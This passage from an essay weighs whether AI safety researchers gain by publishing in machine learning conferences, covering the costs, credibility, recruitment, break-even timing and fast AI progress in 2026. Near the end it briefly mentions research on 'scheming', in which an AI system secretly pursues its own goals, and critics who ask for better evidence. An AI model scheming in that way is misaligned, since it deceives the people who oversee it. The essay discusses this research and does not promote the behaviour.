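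That chatbot would probably have alarmed Hinton and Bengio too. It is harder to tell whether the papers made more people take the danger seriously once it had startled them. Suppose that researchers come to share the concern only if progress in AI startles them and they then find a technical account of the danger that they respect, and that the papers raise the chance of finding one from 30 to 50 per cent. If progress startles one researcher in ten, the papers raise the proportion of researchers who come to share the concern from 3 to 5 per cent. If it startles six in ten, they raise it from 18 to 30 per cent.

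With these invented numbers, the papers would seem almost useless before ChatGPT and would then be responsible for two-fifths of the converts, even though every convert could truthfully say that ChatGPT changed their mind. Bengio's account fits this pattern, since he turned to safety research after ChatGPT. But it fits equally well with the possibility that he would have reached the same conclusion without the papers, from Russell's book and a few forum posts.

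Telling these possibilities apart would require comparing researchers who had read safety papers with similar researchers who hadn't, which the surveys didn't do. The surveys and the converts' own accounts do show fairly clearly that researchers could respect safety research for years without becoming concerned about catastrophe. They can't show whether that concern would have spread as far in 2023 without the earlier safety papers.

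Dan Hendrycks is the clearest link between the papers and the public warnings. He co-wrote both of the widely cited papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose to represent research on noise and outliers, the least dramatic of their categories, and his Center for AI Safety later organised the 2023 statement on extinction. His respected publication record probably made it easier to approach other scientists for their signatures, although the famous names on the list attracted more attention than his did. The Future of Life Institute had gathered similar names, including Bengio's, for an open letter two months earlier, even though it had never depended on conference papers for its standing.

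## The cost in research time, and whether there was time for it to pay

Researchers who write for a conference have less time for research, and the recruits and goodwill that their papers attract may take years to arrive. Publishing could therefore bring every benefit its proponents expected and still be a poor use of time. The fifth premise is that publishing takes little enough time, and brings its benefits soon enough, to beat the alternatives.

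### What a conference paper costs

Part of the time goes into preparing the paper. Researchers can send a few pages to colleagues who already know the problem and care about it. For a conference, they have to explain the problem to strangers, compare their result with earlier work, and run whatever extra experiments a reviewer is likely to ask for. *An alignment journal features and policies* (2026), a plan for a new journal, estimates that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000, including salaries. If a tenth of the effort goes into satisfying the venue, acceptance costs $5,000 to $20,000. Good reviewing would cost less, since the journal's founders intend to pay their reviewers and think about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable.

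Rejection adds delay. In the earlier worked example, a strong paper had a 60 per cent chance of acceptance at each attempt, so authors who give up after three attempts would submit it 1.56 times on average. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months. The leading conferences' deadlines are roughly four months apart, so a paper that one conference rejects and the next accepts waits at least seven months. This delays the credential more than the ideas, because people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts, as Adam Gleave of FAR.ai told Transformer.

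Researchers probably lose the most by choosing topics that conferences will accept, and this loss is the hardest to see because nobody publishes the projects they dropped. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, wanted the new journal to take work that needs closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference, for instance because it doesn't improve a benchmark score. Researchers who need an acceptance this year have a reason to avoid such work. If their best question is worth ten months of ordinary safety research and the nearest publishable one is worth four, choosing the publishable one loses the equivalent of six months of research, even before counting the time spent writing the paper.

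### Krueger, Manheim and Byrnes

In 2023 David Krueger, who wrote the 2020 agenda on existential safety with Andrew Critch, complained on LessWrong that safety researchers outside universities were not publishing in machine learning venues. According to Transformer, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Krueger thought they were ignoring people they had never met who might have useful expertise, at a time when the field was taking more interest in safety. Because the researchers had little incentive to change, he suggested that funders require work that outsiders could read and assess.

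He also wondered whether staying out of the conferences protected researchers from more skilled competitors, though he said he was not accusing anyone of bad motives. One commenter's simpler explanation was that people exaggerate the time academic writing takes because it is boring and frustrating.

David Manheim, a researcher who writes for both journals and forums, supported Krueger with the economic argument that publication is a public good, meaning that most of its benefit goes to people other than the author. Suppose a paper takes two months to write, advances the author's own work by one month, and saves ten other people half a month each. The total benefit is six months, but an author who counts only their own share won't write it. If many authors reason this way, they will all publish too little, even though each can honestly say that the paper wasn't worth their time.

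Manheim also thought that forum writers could too easily mistake their work for progress when a reviewer would quickly see that it had already been done or was not thought through. Some evidence of duplication comes from Transformer, which reports language researchers' complaints that newcomers to interpretability research rarely engage with mainstream venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. Peer review would catch only some of these cases, since one NeurIPS committee can miss earlier work that another finds.

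Steven Byrnes, who approaches alignment through neuroscience, had written no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work. He agreed that somebody should explain safety research to the machine learning community, but academics such as Krueger and the researchers at the Berkeley centre were already doing so all the time. He leaned towards thinking that people worried about catastrophe were putting slightly too much effort into it. For some projects, he argued, aiming at a conference would halve the time left for solving problems and sharing the results with close colleagues, and it would do more damage if it changed which problems people chose. He compared safety researchers to climate modellers, who should spend most of their time building better models with other climate modellers, in whatever jargon they find useful.

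Byrnes also argued that researchers can reach outsiders without a conference. Anyone who can write a machine learning paper can write a blog post in the same plain terms in far less time, and most conference papers don't get many readers. He sometimes contacted the author of a neuroscience paper he had read closely, and heard that he might be the first person to read it that closely apart from the author's collaborators and referees. A researcher who wants something that looks academic and is easy to cite can post a preprint without the wait.

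Both sides could be right about different people. If two researchers in a group of twenty each lost half their output by writing for conferences, the group would lose 5 per cent of its research, which may be worthwhile for having some respected members. If all twenty did it, the group would lose half, and the last few papers would probably add little to its standing. Byrnes's argument is strongest against a rule for everybody, such as Krueger's condition on funding. Manheim replied that Byrnes was unusually active in contacting other scientists and already had a doctorate, while most forum writers had neither advantage. He also recommended starting with a preprint, which provides much of the benefit for less work, so the two disagreed less than it first appeared.

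### What needs peer review and what needs clear writing

Clear writing produced much of what proponents hoped to gain from publishing. *Concrete Problems* was a preprint when the White House quoted it, and the introductions machine learning researchers liked best in Gates and Burns's test were blog posts. A paper's credibility carries over to concerns about catastrophe only if the connection is stated, which is easier to do on a blog, where no reviewer can object and there is no page limit.

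Still, Byrnes's claim that a blog post would do about as well is too strong for an unknown author. Another commenter on Krueger's post had shown forum articles to people in machine learning. Some assumed there was a good reason they had never heard of the author. Others found too little code or mathematics to judge whether the article was right or wrong. An alignment researcher who went through the papers at a leading conference in 2024 noticed that they almost never cited work from the forums, although some presented similar ideas several years after the forums had. Jacob Steinhardt could reach machine learning researchers with a blog partly because his papers had already earned him respect in their field.

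Peer review matters most for careers, because students who want to become professors need accepted papers. It also helps researchers without a famous employer or friends in the field. *An alignment journal features and policies* adds that people who explain AI risk to the public prefer to cite peer-reviewed research, and that workshop papers usually don't meet this need. Under arXiv's 2025 rule on position papers, a paper that argues that AI could be catastrophic, without new results, has to stay on a blog unless it goes through a venue first.

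Finding mistakes requires expert criticism, which researchers can get outside a conference. The planned journal would choose reviewers for each paper from the whole research community, and one of them would write a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. An outsider would learn much more from this summary than from an acceptance alone. MacKinlay and Riedel hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. Victoria Krakovna, who had welcomed *Concrete Problems* in 2016, joined the advisory board. If the journal works, researchers could get serious review without making their question attractive to a machine learning conference, though they would give up some of the prestige of NeurIPS.

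### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a July 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in the effective altruism movement, the philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work people should do decades before a danger arrives. Research on a specific danger is limited by what he called nearsightedness: the further off the danger, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Early researchers may therefore solve the wrong problem, or one that other people would have solved anyway. This is less of a problem for work on growth, which increases the labour available later, because the extra people can work on whatever proves important. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while an hour spent on growth could be worth ten times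 as much.

That might suggest recruiting first and writing papers afterwards, but Ord made an exception for early research that might be necessary to give the subject "enough academic credibility to attract a wealth of mainstream academic attention", and so produce vast growth. This is essentially the credibility rationale. One reader added that doing interesting research attracts people who want to do it, while only talking about research attracts people who like to talk. On this view, work on the cleaning robot's vase problem could have been worth the time even if nobody ever used the solution.

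Ord gave one reason in the essay to start some technical work early, regardless of its effect on recruitment. Some research has to be done in order, as builders must finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next, so people who join late can't do all the stages at once. He called this serial depth. He was least certain about this factor, and the examples he knew from business needed a head start of only a couple of years.

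Ord was relying on a long wait. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher by 2050. He concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Growing the field takes that kind of time. A student who began a doctorate in 2016 would finish around 2021. If they became a professor the next year and immediately took on a student, that student would finish around 2027.

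### When the investment breaks even

Suppose a researcher spends one year on making safety respectable instead of on safety itself, and that this brings in 0.1 extra researchers, who start work five years later. In other words, ten such years produce one new colleague. The extra labour amounts to a tenth of a researcher-year each year, so it takes ten years to replace the year spent, and the investment breaks even after fifteen. In general:

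years to break even = delay + 1 / (extra researchers × value of their time)

The value of the new researchers' time is 1 if a year of their work is worth as much as the year given up. The formula leaves out anyone they recruit in turn. The table gives the results for a year spent in 2016 under different assumptions.

| Extra researchers | Delay | Value of their time | Years to break even | Date |
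|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 years | 1 | 15 | 2031 |
| 0.1 | 1 year | 1 | 11 | 2027 |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 1 | 10 | 2026 |
| 0.1 | 5 years | 3 | 8.3 | 2024 |

These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real yield, but they show why people with different timelines could reasonably disagree about publishing. A donor in 2016 might have given AI a 10 per cent chance of transforming society after ten years and a 90 per cent chance of doing so after forty. On the table's first set of assumptions, the investment returns half a researcher-year in the first case and 3.5 in the second, for a probability-weighted average of 3.2. That is a very good return, and nearly all of it comes from the forty-year case.

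Open Philanthropy did not judge its grants by that average. In 2017 Dewey restated Karnofsky's 2016 estimate as a greater than 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, using a fixed date so that the forecast would not always be twenty years away. He said that the organisation increasingly believed it could make the biggest difference if timelines were short, and that a major test of any project was whether it would be useful if AI with general human abilities arrived within about twenty years. The example barely passes that test, because it returns 1.5 researcher-years if such AI takes the full twenty years to arrive and only half a researcher-year if it takes ten.

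Dewey replied to this worry that building a field could obviously produce results over decades, but he thought that recruiting doctoral students was also "among the best ways" to have experts ready on short timelines. They already had many of the necessary skills and could start thinking about the problems at once. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, for example, presented his work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning at NIPS as a student, years before he became a professor. If students contribute after one year instead of five, the break-even date moves from 2031 to 2027.

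But this is a better argument for funding students than for publishing papers to impress them. A fellowship can draw a student into safety research within months, whereas a paper has to pass review and gain a reputation before it can affect anyone's choice of supervisor. The papers may have influenced governments faster, since the White House quoted *Concrete Problems* about four months after it appeared.

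### The pace of AI in late 2026

AI has moved much faster than most people expected when they made these plans. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of task that an AI system can complete in half its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months. At that rate, it would more than triple in the seven months a paper needs if one conference rejects it and the next accepts it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about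 how long people take. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, although the task lengths themselves were much less certain.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects very little time for slow strategies to work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They meant roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster among them who expected this soonest had given only an even chance of it happening before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly due to AI.

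A forecast that changed so much in three months could change again. AI's research judgment also seems to be improving more slowly than its coding. According to Newsroom America, when METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Human researchers may therefore remain important for longer than the forecasters think. Even so, a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 now looks far too low.

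If extra human researchers stopped mattering at the end of 2027, then on the table's first set of assumptions a year spent on credibility in 2016 would have produced about 0.6 researcher-years, and a year spent in 2020 only 0.2. Ord's point about nearsightedness favors the early work, because by 2024 researchers could experiment on widely used language models instead of toy worlds. If the later work was worth three times as much, the figures rise to 1.8 and 0.6. So the first papers may well have made up for the time they took, while papers written for the same reason in 2020 probably came too late to do so through recruitment. A paper written today to win over a student who will graduate in 2031 is even less likely to make up for its time.

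One reader of Krueger's post drew nearly the opposite conclusion from short timelines. This reader recalled that safety researchers had always planned to do the research first and explain it to the world when the time was right, and argued that the right moment had come because they had run out of time. The argument is good if the aim is to inform officials and other scientists quickly, and a clear preprint might do that better than a paper that takes seven months to appear.

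### Outside the universities

Many safety researchers have already decided not to wait. Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy (since renamed), says they built their own system of nonprofits, training programmes and forums, and argues that they left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects rapid progress within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." The new system is good at some things that doctoral programmes do slowly. Applications to one programme that pairs newcomers with mentors rose about twentyfold in three years.

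Safety researchers who publish outside mainstream conferences get less criticism from people who don't share their assumptions. Transformer cites a group of researchers who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with research on ape language fifty years ago. They argued that in both fields a small circle of scientists could read too much into the behavior they hoped or feared to find. The critics took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it. Conference reviewers who doubt the danger might ask for that evidence, but they might also reject good work because they find its subject strange.

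Researchers who leave universities for AI companies exchange conference review for review by their employer. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Expecting this review affected which projects people were willing to start. Conference reviewers may care too much about benchmarks, but they have less reason to worry about the company's image.

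Some of the most important evidence is now outside peer review, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Conference reviewers could not examine that evidence, and neither can officials who have to act on the conclusions. Those officials have to rely on METR's reputation, which it built mostly by testing AI systems and publishing the results on its own website.
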